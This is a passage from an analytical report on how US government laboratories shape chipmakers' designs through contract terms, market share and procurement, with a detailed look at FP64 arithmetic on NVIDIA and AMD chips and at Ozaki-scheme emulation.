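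Ownership terms can also affect which research a company agrees to do, as happened in the DOE's fusion-energy programme. Private investors were supplying most of the money, but the programme started from standard terms written for projects in which the government pays most of the cost. According to the *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026), negotiations took a year. Even after the DOE made concessions, companies removed technical milestones from their contracts to avoid the remaining intellectual-property obligations.

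The government paid up to 60% of the cost of the Forward programmes, which gave chipmakers more reason to accept its terms. But they could still have kept their most valuable ideas out of the contracts and developed them with their own money. The laboratories would then have paid for less valuable ideas, probably without knowing it.

### Foreign companies

Oak Ridge National Laboratory said it would review New Frontiers proposals only from companies based in the United States or from American subsidiaries. A foreign-owned company with an American subsidiary could therefore bid, but the laboratory warned that such a company might not keep all its patents and copyrights. Employees who were not American citizens could work on the projects if they could legally be employed. Vendors needed DOE approval only for dealings with organisations in countries that the US government had designated as risky.

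Arm's part in PathForward shows how a foreign-owned company could get the same rights as an American one. Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies. Its American subsidiary was to help Cray with the instruction set and architecture of an exascale node. Because the subsidiary's parent was British and belonged to SoftBank of Japan, Cray's waiver didn't cover the subsidiary, and Arm had to apply for its own.

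The U.S. Department of Energy granted the waiver, noting that Arm was matching the full $2.64 million of its subcontract, for a total of $5.28 million, and that Americans would do about 85% of the work. In return, Arm agreed that products using the new inventions would be made substantially in the United States, unless it could show that this was not commercially feasible. Arm doesn't manufacture chips, so it had to impose this condition on its licensees, which were not parties to the contract.

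The Department of Energy (2022) also modified the standard patent clause in contracts at NERSC, Berkeley Lab's computing centre, to encourage domestic manufacturing by small companies.

The DOE expected Arm's waiver to have no material effect on competition in the United States, because American rivals that bid for PathForward contracts or worked as subcontractors would receive the same terms. But companies outside the programme received neither the money nor early access to the laboratories' plans. A country without a large laboratory or a major chipmaker is in a similar position and may have to choose a supercomputer knowing much less about future chips than the DOE does.

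American taxpayers paid for the programme, so it is reasonable for American companies to benefit first. Some results eventually reach others, as the improved error correction in HBM3 memory did.

### Failed ideas

Keeping failures secret can waste other people's time. For example, a laboratory in another country that read AMD's 2015 article on its exascale processor could have spent money on non-volatile memory after AMD had already dropped it.

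AMD later corrected the record in its retrospective papers, so confidentiality during development need not prevent an honest account afterwards. But AMD published them after its processors had powered the first exascale machine, when admitting earlier mistakes did it little harm. A vendor whose whole project failed has much less reason to write such a history. The DOE could make the final milestone payment conditional on a public account of what didn't work, published when the secrecy period ends.

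### Dependence on one vendor

A laboratory that works closely with one vendor can find it hard to switch to another. Its programmers learn the vendor's tools, adapt their software to its processors and know more about its future chips than about anyone else's. The vendor can then ignore some of the laboratory's requests without much risk of losing the next order.

The Exascale Computing Project tried to keep its software portable. Kothe reports that many of its applications began with code written for particular GPUs and later moved to shared libraries or to tools such as Kokkos and RAJA, which let one program run on different makers' chips. NNSA developed both tools as its hardware became more varied. The project also paid to make HIP, AMD's programming system, work on Intel's Aurora, and SYCL, the standard that Intel favours, work on AMD's Frontier. Portable software makes a buyer's threat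 to switch suppliers more believable, although programmers may lose some speed or spend extra time tuning code for each chip.

Open-source hardware would remove much of the need for secrecy, because anyone can inspect and reuse the designs. Scheffler (2026) argues that open designs could let engineers combine chiplets from different sources without royalties, NDAs or dependence on one vendor. He points to a family of open designs that has been made into chips more than 60 times, but says that open designs, design software and manufacturing data lag behind the best proprietary ones. A laboratory that needs one of the world's fastest machines therefore still has to buy proprietary chips and accept their makers' secrecy terms.

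## When does it pay a chipmaker to build what a government wants?

A laboratory can read a vendor's secret roadmap, object to it in time and have a good argument, and the vendor may still refuse because the change would lose money. Building the feature pays if

*N* + *mQ* + *S* ≥ *D* + *O*

The left side adds up what the vendor gains and the right side what it gives up. The example below uses invented figures.

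| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Public money for development | $100 million |
| *m* | Profit on each chip the government buys | $10,000 |
| *Q* | Number of chips the government will buy | 30,000 |
| *S* | Value of the feature in other markets | To be found |
| *D* | Cost of developing the feature | $400 million |
| *O* | Profit lost by diverting scarce factory capacity and engineers | $300 million |

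The vendor earns $300 million in profit from the order (30,000 × $10,000) and gets $100 million in development money, so the government's offer is worth $400 million. The vendor gives up $700 million, so the feature must be worth at least $300 million in other markets.

*Q* should include only chips that the government wouldn't buy without the feature. If a laboratory is going to buy 30,000 of the vendor's chips anyway, its order gives the vendor no reason to add the feature, and *S* has to reach $600 million. A laboratory that can't easily change supplier is in this position.

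*S* can also be negative. If the feature takes up space on every chip and commercial customers therefore pay $100 less for each of five million chips, the vendor loses $500 million. It would do better to make a separate version for the laboratories, even though that raises *D*.

If *S* is above $700 million, the vendor will build the feature without any help, and public money can at most make it arrive sooner. The government's offer therefore changes the decision only if *S* is between $300 million and $700 million. The DOE was aiming for this range with the Forward programmes. But the vendor knows *S* better than the laboratory does, and has reason to understate it to get a larger subsidy.

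### Reused parts and scarce factories

| Change to the example | *S* must reach |
|---|---|
| None | $300 million |
| Reused chiplets cut *D* to $150 million | $50 million |
| Spare capacity cuts *O* to zero | Zero |
| A shortage raises *O* to $600 million | $600 million |
| A second government doubles *Q*, with *O* unchanged | Zero |

Chiplets lower *D* because the vendor can replace one or two dies and keep the rest of the package, as AMD did when it turned the MI300A into the MI300X. The vendor needs new masks only for the dies it changes. It still has to test the new combination and write software for it, so the cost of a small change can be out of proportion to the area of silicon changed.

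Shortages raise *O* and can cancel the entire value of a public order. If a factory is full, every chip made for a laboratory displaces one that the vendor could have sold to someone else. If those other sales would have earned the same profit of $10,000 per chip, the vendor gains $300 million from the government's order and loses $300 million elsewhere, before counting its engineers' time. The order helps the vendor only if the government pays more per chip than the cloud companies do.

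Capacity was very scarce in late 2026. NVIDIA's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The company attributed the latest increase mainly to agreements to buy memory over several years. A scientific chip with a lot of stacked memory would compete for the same supply.

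A government can sometimes use its legal powers to get around a shortage. The DOE secured parts for its exascale machines during the chip shortage that began in the pandemic by invoking national security priorities, but this gave the vendors no reason to design the parts differently.

Delay to the main product also adds to *O*, and could be the largest part of it. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, or about $1.5 billion a week. At the company's gross margin of 74.8%, losing one week of those sales would cost about $1.15 billion, nearly three times the government's whole offer in the example. Much of that money would probably arrive later or come from sales of the previous chip. But a manager who has to approve a late change for a laboratory will worry about even a small chance of missing the release date.

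### Public and commercial spending

NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $89.0 billion in the previous quarter (NVIDIA, 2026). Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies and similar customers, accounted for $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion. AMD's data-centre revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for the year, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), though this also covers buildings and other equipment.

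The DOE's spending is far smaller. Its Frontier supercomputer cost more than $600 million, which NVIDIA's data-centre business now takes in about every 12 hours. The five Forward rounds cost the public at least $457 million over roughly a decade.

By a rough estimate, the DOE would account for about 0.14% of the market. The estimate assumes that the department buys one $600 million machine a year, that all the money goes to NVIDIA or AMD, and that it spends another $50 million a year on vendor research, about the average for the Forward programmes. It also assumes that both companies keep selling at the rate of their latest quarter. The DOE would then spend $650 million a year in a market of about $464 billion.

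The DOE's true share of these companies' sales is probably lower, because part of a machine's price covers its assembly, storage and network. But the estimate covers only the DOE, not military agencies, universities or other governments. Even if all public buyers together spent ten times as much as the DOE, they would account for only 1.4% of sales.

The same $650 million would be 0.15% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue but 1.9% of AMD's, which also includes sales of server CPUs. A laboratory can therefore expect more attention from AMD. AMD had even more reason to listen in 2018, when it was bidding for Frontier and had few other large customers for its data-centre GPUs.

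A government that accounts for a small share of a chipmaker's sales can still influence its designs, because the vendor weighs the gain from a particular feature against its cost, and a profitable order is still profitable for a very large company. But the government can rarely make up for a feature that commercial customers dislike. Lockwood, in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, goes further and argues that the department can no longer sustain competition among chipmakers by itself. Lockwood, who left a DOE laboratory for the AI industry, wrote the essay in 2024 in response to the department's questions about a proposed AI programme. He pointed out that just four customers then provided almost half of NVIDIA's quarterly revenue, each buying more than the DOE's computing programmes could afford.

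### The National Academies study

The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) had reached a similar view of NNSA. The National Academies, a private body that advises the US government on science, examined how the agency should get its computers after the first exascale machines. The study found that cloud companies had "much greater market influence than NNSA in terms of both technology and talent". Buyers of the largest scientific computers could no longer dictate specifications, because their market was too small, their purchases too infrequent and the financial risk to vendors too high.

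HPE was assembling every US exascale system, which the National Academies considered a technical and economic risk. This also weakens the buyer's position, because an integrator with no rival can expect the order even if it doesn't offer what the laboratory asked for. The DOE still had some choice of processor, since HPE built both AMD-based and Intel-based machines.

In their study, the National Academies called co-design "a modest success to date". They said it had relied heavily on standard commercial components and left much of the work on hardware and system software to the vendors. They expected the laboratories to take on more of that work, including the design of accelerators. This assessment carries more weight than the DOE's praise for its own programmes, though the committee was not made up entirely of outsiders. Its members included people from NVIDIA, Google and Argonne, as well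 as a retired weapons-laboratory scientist (Yelick, 2023).

The committee described four ways for NNSA to buy future machines. Each changes the vendor's calculation differently.

| Way to buy | Effect on the calculation | Drawback, according to the National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ordering a large machine every few years | Very little | Perhaps one bidder or none, and a higher price |
| Assemble machines in the laboratories | Moves some cost and risk from vendors to the government | Needs expertise that the laboratories would struggle to build up |
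| Work with cloud companies | Lowers *D* by starting from hardware they already design | They may not want such a specialised customer |
| Hire defence contractors and pay their costs plus a fee | Makes *N* cover nearly all of *D* | A much higher final cost |

Lockwood's essay gives a reason to doubt the cloud option. He quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying the company turned away customers who wanted raw GPUs for training because demand for running finished models was so high. A laboratory that wanted its chips would have to be worth more to Microsoft than the customers it already turns away.

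The National Academies recommended that NNSA combine two strategies, "join them" and "beat them". Under the first, which would be its main approach, NNSA would adopt commercial AI hardware and rework its mathematics to suit that hardware. Under the second, it would work with start-ups and larger vendors to develop accelerators for its own most demanding calculations, and connect them to commercial chips as chiplets. This second strategy requires much more public money, as well as hardware designers, whom the industry pays better than the laboratories can.

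They also wanted to move away from fixed-price contracts for products that don't exist yet, which had put too much risk on both sides. They warned that one day no vendor might be willing to develop a suitable machine. That had not happened by late 2026, when NNSA had suppliers for both Mission and Vision.

NNSA does not appear to have published a formal response. According to Yelick, it had given the committee no specific roadmap to evaluate, and the study recommended that NNSA write one and have an outside panel review it within a year. The closest thing to a reply came from Livermore's Neely, who said in an article republished by StatNano (2023) that the laboratory was already carrying out some of the recommendations, particularly by working more closely with cloud providers. Livermore and Amazon were exploring shared interests in cloud and scientific computing, and early talks with vendors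 had begun about their roadmaps for a machine due around 2030.

Mission and Vision fit the "join them" strategy fairly well because they use NVIDIA's commercial chips. But HPE is assembling them too, so three years after the study the agency still depended heavily on the same integrator.

### Do laboratories need things before everyone else?

The DOE's supporters respond to the figures on market share by arguing that scientific computing runs into problems years before commercial computing does, so a feature that seems to serve only the laboratories often turns out to have a large market. The Exascale Computing Project, for example, describes the Forward programmes as investments that also advanced AI.

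There is some good evidence that features laboratories need can also be useful to commercial buyers. The improved error correction in HBM3 memory now serves both, and liquid cooling has become common. In software, scientists had long used a system called MPI to pass messages between the processors of a large machine. Cloud companies began with simpler tools designed to cope with unreliable hardware, but some later turned to MPI or similar methods to train neural networks, according to the National Academies.

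Memory bandwidth is another shared need. The main simulation codes at Los Alamos spend much of their time waiting for memory, and the speed of the arithmetic units rarely limits them. When the laboratory tried Intel processors with stacked memory, two of its codes ran about eight times as fast without any changes to the code. AI models also need fast memory, so a laboratory's request for more of it has a high *S*.

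But AI models and weapons simulations share only some of their hardware needs. AI models mostly read large, regular blocks of numbers, while many weapons simulations read from scattered places in memory and change their data structures as they run. The DOE's needs also don't always foreshadow a commercial market, and they didn't for the non-volatile memory that AMD abandoned.

Chipmakers' designs can also influence government computers. NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, now essential to AI, appeared in Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer in 2018. Lockwood argues that Summit had no bearing on their invention, because they weren't prominent in its launch announcement or its later scientific results. A press release is weak evidence of why engineers designed a circuit, but nobody has shown that the laboratories asked for Tensor Cores.

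Even where the argument is right, the government deserves less credit than the argument's supporters suggest. If a vendor already knows that a feature has a large market, it will build the feature without public money. A laboratory makes a difference when the vendor has underestimated that market. In the earlier example, suppose the vendor puts *S* at $200 million and refuses the government's offer. If it then concludes from a very large machine's failure records that the true value is $350 million, it will accept the same offer. The improvement to HBM3 may have happened in roughly this way.

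The laboratories could give this kind of help more easily when they had the largest computers. Commercial data centres had overtaken the DOE's by 2023, according to the National Academies, and cloud companies now find many scaling problems themselves. Lockwood notes that Oak Ridge took four years to go from hundreds of petaflops to an exaflop, while Microsoft took less than two. The laboratories probably still know more about irregular simulations, but that knowledge is useful to a chipmaker only if other customers want to run such simulations.

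### Science versions of commercial chips

NVIDIA seems to expect such customers. On 16 November 2026 it announced Rubin HPC, a version of its Rubin GPU for simulation and data analysis, due in 2028. The chip will have more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with 28,672 in the standard Rubin. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia finally reveals new Rubin GPU with almost 3X more CUDA cores* (2026), it will also speed up work on sparse data, where a program needs only scattered items from a large set. That should help with some of the irregular memory use that slows the laboratories' codes.

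Ian Buck of NVIDIA explained the chip by citing AI agents that run simulations to test their ideas. If companies start using agents to design drugs or materials, they will need much more simulation, and *S* for scientific features will rise without government action. But Buck was selling a product, and this demand was still unproven.

*D* may also be fairly low. The core count suggests a package of four dies similar to the planned Rubin Ultra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026), so NVIDIA could reuse much of its work on that chip. At the time, NVIDIA had not disclosed the layout, the memory or the FP64 speed.

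Competition gives NVIDIA another reason. AMD's MI430X, also a science version of an AI chip, is due in 2027 and will be used in both Oak Ridge's Discovery and France's Alice Recoque supercomputers, according to Clubic's *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre* (2026). Together, the two governments give AMD a larger *Q* than either could alone. The MI430X has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as AMD's MI455X AI chip, which suggests that AMD kept much of the package and so held down *D*.

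These two chips show that vendors will make versions for science even during a shortage, but it is unclear how much governments influenced that decision. Sales figures would help by showing whether most of the chips are bought for public supercomputers or by drug and engineering companies.

AI design tools could make such versions cheaper. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports that NVIDIA is working with Cadence and Synopsys, the main suppliers of chip-design software, to speed up simulation, verification and layout. NVIDIA's Tim Costa said that AI lets engineers explore far more design alternatives. The company expects to shorten verification runs by using its own Vera processors. This work is helping to design Vera's successor, Rosa, due in 2028. None of this yet provides a published figure for the saving on a small variant.

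International Business Strategies estimates that a 2-nanometre chip costs $725 million to design, including $468 million for software and verification. Tools that halved the cost of both would cut the total by almost a third. In the invented example, halving *D* to $200 million would reduce the necessary *S* from $300 million to $100 million.

AI tools save engineers' time, and whether the laboratories benefit depends on how vendors use it. A company could make more specialised chips, or release its best-selling AI chip sooner. The tools don't add stacked memory or factory capacity, so *O* could stay high even if design became almost free. NVIDIA might then decide that a small scientific variant isn't worth making, even if it is easy to design.

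Start-ups may gain more from building what a government wants. A company such as NextSilicon has no best-selling AI chip to delay, so its main cost in adding a scientific feature is the design work. It would still have to compete with NVIDIA for memory and manufacturing capacity, so a laboratory that wanted its chips might help more by helping it reserve that capacity than by paying for the design.

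## Did public laboratories keep high-precision arithmetic in AI chips?

FP64 is a good test of government influence because laboratories want it and AI companies have little use for it. In the calculation above, its value in the AI market is close to zero, or negative if FP64 units take chip area from low-precision ones. If chipmakers keep FP64, it is probably for customers who run simulations, and many of the largest of those customers are public.

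The results so far are mixed. NVIDIA removed nearly all FP64 from one AI chip but kept a moderate amount in the next. AMD has removed nearly all FP64 from its newest AI chip and plans a separate chip with far more than any earlier GPU.

### FP64 speeds by chip

A GPU can do FP64 arithmetic in its vector units, which can run almost any calculation, or in its matrix units, which are often faster but only multiply matrices. Vendors sometimes advertise whichever speed is higher, so the table lists the two separately. Its figures come from Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC* (2026), The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision*, AMD, and *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, a study by the AMD researchers Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026).

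| Chip | Vector FP64, teraflops | Matrix FP64, teraflops |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 34 | 67 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 37 | 37 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 (preliminary) | 200 (by emulation) |
| AMD MI300X | 81.7 | 163.4 |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | No separate figure |
| AMD MI430X | 288 (AMD's projection) | No separate figure |

The B300, a version of the B200 that NVIDIA rebalanced for AI, is 97% slower than the B200 at FP64 arithmetic. The laboratories did not prevent this cut, whatever they told NVIDIA about the chip.

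Rubin is better evidence for the public laboratories' influence. It is NVIDIA's main AI chip, yet it is 26 times as fast as the B300 at vector FP64. NVIDIA (2026) lists native FP64 first when it describes the platform's value for science, and names the DOE's Doudna machine at Berkeley Lab and the Los Alamos systems among those that will use it. A rack with 144 of the GPUs offers about 5 petaflops of native FP64. NVIDIA evidently thinks these customers are worth some chip area that it could have used for AI. But they include companies as well as laboratories, and Rubin's FP64 speed is slightly below that of the H100, which came out four years earlier.

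FP64 has also become more expensive on NVIDIA's chips. In 2025 The Next Platform estimated that a teraflop of vector FP64 cost $582 on NVIDIA's H100 and $875 on its newer B200, compared with $275 on AMD's MI300X. At those prices, the GPUs for one exaflop of peak vector speed would cost $875 million with B200s and $275 million with MI300Xs.

### How much FP64 speed can a program use?

Peak FP64 speed matters less for programs limited by memory bandwidth. The usual way to estimate the effect is to count the calculations a program does for each byte it fetches from memory. The program's top speed is the chip's peak speed or the memory bandwidth multiplied by that count, whichever is lower.

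Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, estimates that grid calculations like the flame simulation described earlier perform about 0.5 operations per byte of data read or written. The B300's memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, enough for 4 teraflops of such calculations, but its FP64 units can do only about 1.25 teraflops, which leaves about two-thirds of the memory's speed unused.

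The next table applies the same rule to programs with 0.5, 2 and 10 operations per byte. It includes the MI250X, the accelerator in Frontier, as a baseline. The results are upper limits in teraflops for programs that use only native vector units.

| Chip | Memory, TB/s | 0.5 per byte | 2 per byte | 10 per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI250X | 3.2 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 32 |
| B300 | 8 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
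| Rubin | 22 | 11 | 33 | 33 |
| MI455X | 23.3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MI430X | 23.3 | 11.7 | 46.6 | 233 |

A laboratory whose programs mostly resemble the flame simulation would gain almost nothing from choosing the MI430X over Rubin, although the MI430X has nearly nine times the peak FP64 speed. For a program with 10 operations per byte, the MI430X could be seven times as fast as Rubin. The B300 would be slower than Frontier's accelerator on all three.

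Świrydowicz and colleagues measured where real programs fall in this range. They ran 47 configurations of 11 scientific applications and benchmarks on AMD's current chips and examined 131 of the routines inside them. Memory speed limited most of these routines. But when they projected the results onto newer chips, arithmetic became the limit for about 50 more routines on Rubin and roughly 100 on the MI455X. They conclude that a vendor can't safely cut FP64 just because memory speed limits today's programs, since a large enough cut would make arithmetic the limit instead.

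That is correct, but a program can reach the arithmetic limit on a new chip and still run faster than before. A program that does 2 operations per byte is limited by arithmetic on Rubin, yet it could run five times as fast there as on Frontier's accelerator. In the projection, scientists would leave part of Rubin's memory speed unused, which they might accept if the chip is otherwise good. The researchers also counted routines without weighting them by how much time laboratories spend running them. They work for the company that sells the MI430X, which they recommend in the paper.

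At least one program has clearly lost speed on the B300. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026) examines the computers needed to correct a telescope's optics many times a second. It finds the B300 much slower than the B200 for one important calculation, even though the newer chip has better memory. However, the analysis used FP64 as a precaution, because nobody had established how much precision the telescope needs. Some of the demand for FP64 may come from similar caution, and careful testing could reduce that demand.

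Scientists disagree about how much this matters. In an online discussion among Fortran programmers, *The AI era is pulling FP64 hardware away from scientific HPC*, a researcher in fluid dynamics worried that FP64 would survive only in expensive niche chips. One reply argued that memory speed limits most applications and that the vendors were separating their scientific and AI products. Another expected scientific hardware to become a niche again, as it was 30 years earlier, and to cost more.

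### How emulation works

NVIDIA has responded to the laboratories by using low-precision units to produce FP64 results. Its method is based on the Ozaki scheme, which replaces one high-precision matrix multiplication with many low-precision ones.

The principle is the same as in long multiplication. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers and has to work out 1,234 × 5,678. It can split the first number into slices of 12 and 34, and the second into 56 and 78, and then multiply every pair:

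- 12 × 56 = 672, worth 6,720,000 in its proper place
- 12 × 78 = 936, worth 93,600
- 34 × 56 = 1,904, worth 190,400
- 34 × 78 = 2,652

The four results add up to 7,006,652, which is exactly right even though the machine never multiplied a four-digit number.

On a GPU, the software first scales the numbers in each row or column so that they share a common exponent. It then cuts them into 8-bit slices and puts the matching slices into separate matrices. The matrix units multiply these and keep the totals in 32 bits, which leaves room to add about 130,000 products without rounding. Finally, the software shifts the results to their proper places and adds them.

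An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, including one that the format leaves implicit. A simple version of the scheme needs eight slices, because every 8-bit slice uses one bit for its sign. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) describes a version that stores the sign only once, so seven slices are enough. The software can skip pairs of slices whose products are too small to affect the answer, which leaves 36 multiplications with eight slices and 28 with seven, or 22% fewer.

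A newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders instead of slices. To multiply 23 by 37, for example, it could divide both numbers by 9, 10 and 11 and keep only the remainders. These are 5, 3 and 1 for 23, and 1, 7 and 4 for 37. Multiplying the matching remainders gives 5, 21 and 4, and 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10. Only one number below 990 (9 × 10 × 11) leaves remainders of 5, 1 and 4: 851, which is 23 × 37. Ozaki II needs one multiplication for each divisor, and Świrydowicz and colleagues report that 15 or 16 divisors are enough for FP64 accuracy with 8-bit whole numbers.

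Both versions work less well when the numbers in a row differ greatly in size. If one number is about a million times smaller than the largest, its first significant digit comes 20 bits further down, so the software needs up to three more slices to keep all of its digits. Covering the whole range of FP64 would take about 2,100 bits, or more than 260 slices, which would make emulation too slow to be useful. Schwarz and colleagues' software therefore first estimates how many bits the data needs. It switches to the chip's native FP64 units if emulation would be slower, or if the data contains infinities or invalid values.

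NVIDIA's method thus depends on the chip having some native FP64. Rubin has 33 teraflops of it to fall back on, but a B300 has little more than one.

### Measured speed and accuracy

Emulation saves time only for large matrices. For a matrix 1,000 numbers wide, the software splits a million numbers and the chip does a billion multiplications. At 10,000 wide, the software splits 100 times as many numbers but the chip does 1,000 times as many multiplications, so splitting takes a smaller share of the time. Świrydowicz and colleagues timed native FP64 against Ozaki II with 16 divisors and 8-bit whole numbers. The GB300 in their tests combines B300 GPUs with an NVIDIA CPU.

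| Matrix width | MI355X, native / emulated | B200, native / emulated | GB300, native / emulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38 / 7 | 27 / 8 | 1.1 / 3.2 |
| 4,096 | 66 / 66 | 35 / 74 | 1.1 / 7.6 |
| 16,384 | 69 / 124 | 36 / 131 | 1.1 / 8.9 |
| 32,768 | 66 / 134 | 36 / 127 | 1.1 / 9.1 |

Emulation doubled the speed of AMD's own chip on the largest matrices. AMD is arguing against relying on emulation, which gives this result some credibility. The GB300 did much better with 8-bit floating-point numbers, reaching 74 teraflops on the largest matrices with 12 divisors.

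Schwarz and colleagues report speedups of up to 2.3 times on NVIDIA's GB200 and 13.2 times on its RTX Pro 6000. These figures include the safety checks, which add less than 10% to the running time. The speedup depends heavily on how little native FP64 capacity a chip has. Emulated FP64 on the GB300 was 67 times as fast as the chip's native FP64, but only about twice as fast as native FP64 on a B200.

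Emulation also needs a lot of memory. For matrices 40,960 numbers wide, the two inputs and the result took up 37.5 gigabytes, and the working space raised the total to about 120 gigabytes. A laboratory might have to use smaller matrices or spread the work over more GPUs, which would cancel part of the gain.

NVIDIA and AMD disagreed publicly in January 2026 about the accuracy of emulated FP64 arithmetic. According to ServerNews' *FP64 у вас ненастоящий*, NVIDIA's Dan Ernst said that emulation was at least as accurate as hardware matrix units. AMD's Nicholas Malaya replied that emulation did well on benchmarks such as LINPACK but could fail in combustion and materials science, where small changes in the input can greatly change the answer.

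Malaya's later tests with Świrydowicz only partly support him. For single multiplications, emulation came very close to the native result, even with matrices that were extremely sensitive to small changes. Ozaki II also gave identical answers on all three GPUs, while native FP64 did not. That could help a laboratory that has to reproduce an old result on a new machine.

Large differences in scale did cause errors. The researchers multiplied each column of one matrix by a random power of two and divided the matching row of the other by the same number, which leaves the true product unchanged. Native FP64 was unaffected, but emulation became less accurate as the range grew. Once the powers reached about 2<sup>34</sup> in both directions, even the size of the result was wrong. Mixing units in one matrix, such as pressures in the millions with concentrations of a billionth, widens the range in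 the same way. These tests used a fixed number of divisors, and NVIDIA designed its estimate of the required bits to catch such cases.

An automatic choice can also go wrong. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) tested emulation on a GB200 for one calculation used in simulations of flows and waves. Fixed versions of the original scheme with seven or eight slices were accurate enough. An adaptive version stopped adding slices far too early, and its errors were more than ten trillion times as large as those of the fixed versions. All four settings of Ozaki II also failed, and emulation was not worthwhile at the accuracy the calculation needed. The paper does not extend this result to other programs.

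The most serious limitation is that most scientific programs do not spend most of their time multiplying large matrices. Such multiplication did not dominate the FP64 work in ten of the eleven applications that Świrydowicz and colleagues examined. They estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. It is still unclear how well these schemes handle division, square roots and functions such as logarithms, according to *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery*.

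Matsuoka, who directs Japan's public RIKEN computing centre, thinks emulation can be used much more widely. He argues that programmers can recast many common calculations, including grid calculations, as matrix multiplications and keep the intermediate results on the chip so that memory traffic hardly increases. With 12 divisors, his method takes 37 low-precision operations for each FP64 operation. Dividing Rubin's 8-bit speed of 17,500 teraflops by 37 gives a ceiling of 473 FP64 teraflops, more than twice the 200 that NVIDIA advertises.

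Matsuoka's figures are mostly projections. For the B300, the same calculation gives 135 teraflops, while the AMD researchers measured 74 on the GB300. He also accepts some exceptions. Calculations on sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros, would for now go back to the native units. A three-dimensional Fourier transform, which many simulations use to break a field into waves, would take 63 to 87 milliseconds on a B300. This is faster than with the chip's native FP64, but slower than the 13 milliseconds it would take if memory were the only limit.

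He proposes closing these gaps with small additions to the chip, such as a circuit that splits numbers as they arrive from memory. A vendor that refuses to put thousands of large FP64 multipliers on every chip might agree if laboratories asked instead for a small, cheaper unit that makes its existing AI circuits more useful for science.

NVIDIA has already taken a step in this direction. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах* reports that Rubin supports TI16, a number format that holds whole numbers from −2,047 to 2,047 and speeds up both versions of the Ozaki scheme. NVIDIA added Ozaki II to its mathematical library in November 2026. Scientific users benefit from the format, but NVIDIA has not said that a laboratory asked for it.

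Good emulation could also weaken the laboratories' bargaining position, because vendors have less reason to offer native FP64 if they know the laboratories have a fallback. Matsuoka reports that the DOE's Genesis Mission has named emulation as the fallback for accurate simulation on AI hardware.

### AMD's MI430X

AMD is keeping native FP64 in the MI430X, which it also intends for governments that want their own AI computers. The chip has the same memory as the MI455X, but AMD has to make different compute dies for it, with arithmetic units and data paths designed for 64-bit numbers, according to heise online's *Back to basics*. The chip also has AI units, though fewer than the MI455X.

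In May, AMD (2026) projected that the MI430X would deliver more than 200 teraflops of FP64, and by July its engineers had raised the projection to 288. Both figures are theoretical peaks, and nobody outside the company has tested the chip. Oak Ridge National Laboratory now expects to receive Discovery, a supercomputer that will use the MI430X, in 2028.

Public demand very probably caused AMD to make the MI430X. The best evidence is the MI455X, a chip of the same generation that AMD designed only for AI customers, which has 5 teraflops of FP64. All three supercomputers that AMD names as users of the MI430X (Discovery, Alice Recoque in France and Herder in Germany) are publicly funded. The timing also fits, because a chip due in 2027 would probably still have been in planning when Discovery's bidders were preparing their proposals.

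It is much less clear that Oak Ridge's order was decisive. Its tender set no minimum FP64 speed, though the test programs may have had the same effect, since an AI chip with 5 teraflops of FP64 would probably have done badly on them. But AMD might have planned the MI430X before the tender, perhaps to win scientific customers from NVIDIA, or for the European machines. AMD also argues that AI companies will need accurate simulations to produce training data, and if it believes this, it expects commercial buyers too. An AMD roadmap from before the tender opened in July 2024 would help settle this, as would the terms of any development contract for Discovery.

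The MI430X's speed also reduces the number of chips a laboratory needs. About 7,200 MI430Xs would match the theoretical peak of Frontier's 37,632 accelerators. AMD can recover the cost of the extra dies only if laboratories want much faster machines than Frontier or if other customers buy the chip. ServerNews reports that some scientists fear AMD won't be very interested in making the chip, because AI accelerators earn more.

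NVIDIA may also be moving back towards native FP64. It has not given an FP64 speed for Rubin HPC, but Ernst has spoken of native FP64 matrix capability for the company's scientific hardware, according to Clubic. If Rubin HPC has this capability, which NVIDIA cut back after the H100, it will arrive a year after AMD's rival chip is due. The laboratories' habit of buying from both companies would then have helped to bring it back, even if the scientific argument persuaded nobody at NVIDIA.

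### Sandia's test of NextSilicon

Sandia has responded by testing chips from the start-up NextSilicon through its Vanguard programme, which buys prototype computers to find out whether a new technology could run the NNSA's simulations. Thuc Hoang, who directs the NNSA's simulation programme, said in 2024 that prototypes let the agency study technologies "at a time when laboratory influence can result in more beneficial outcomes". Sandia had by then been working with NextSilicon for more than three years, according to the laboratory's *Sandia partners with NextSilicon and Penguin Solutions*.

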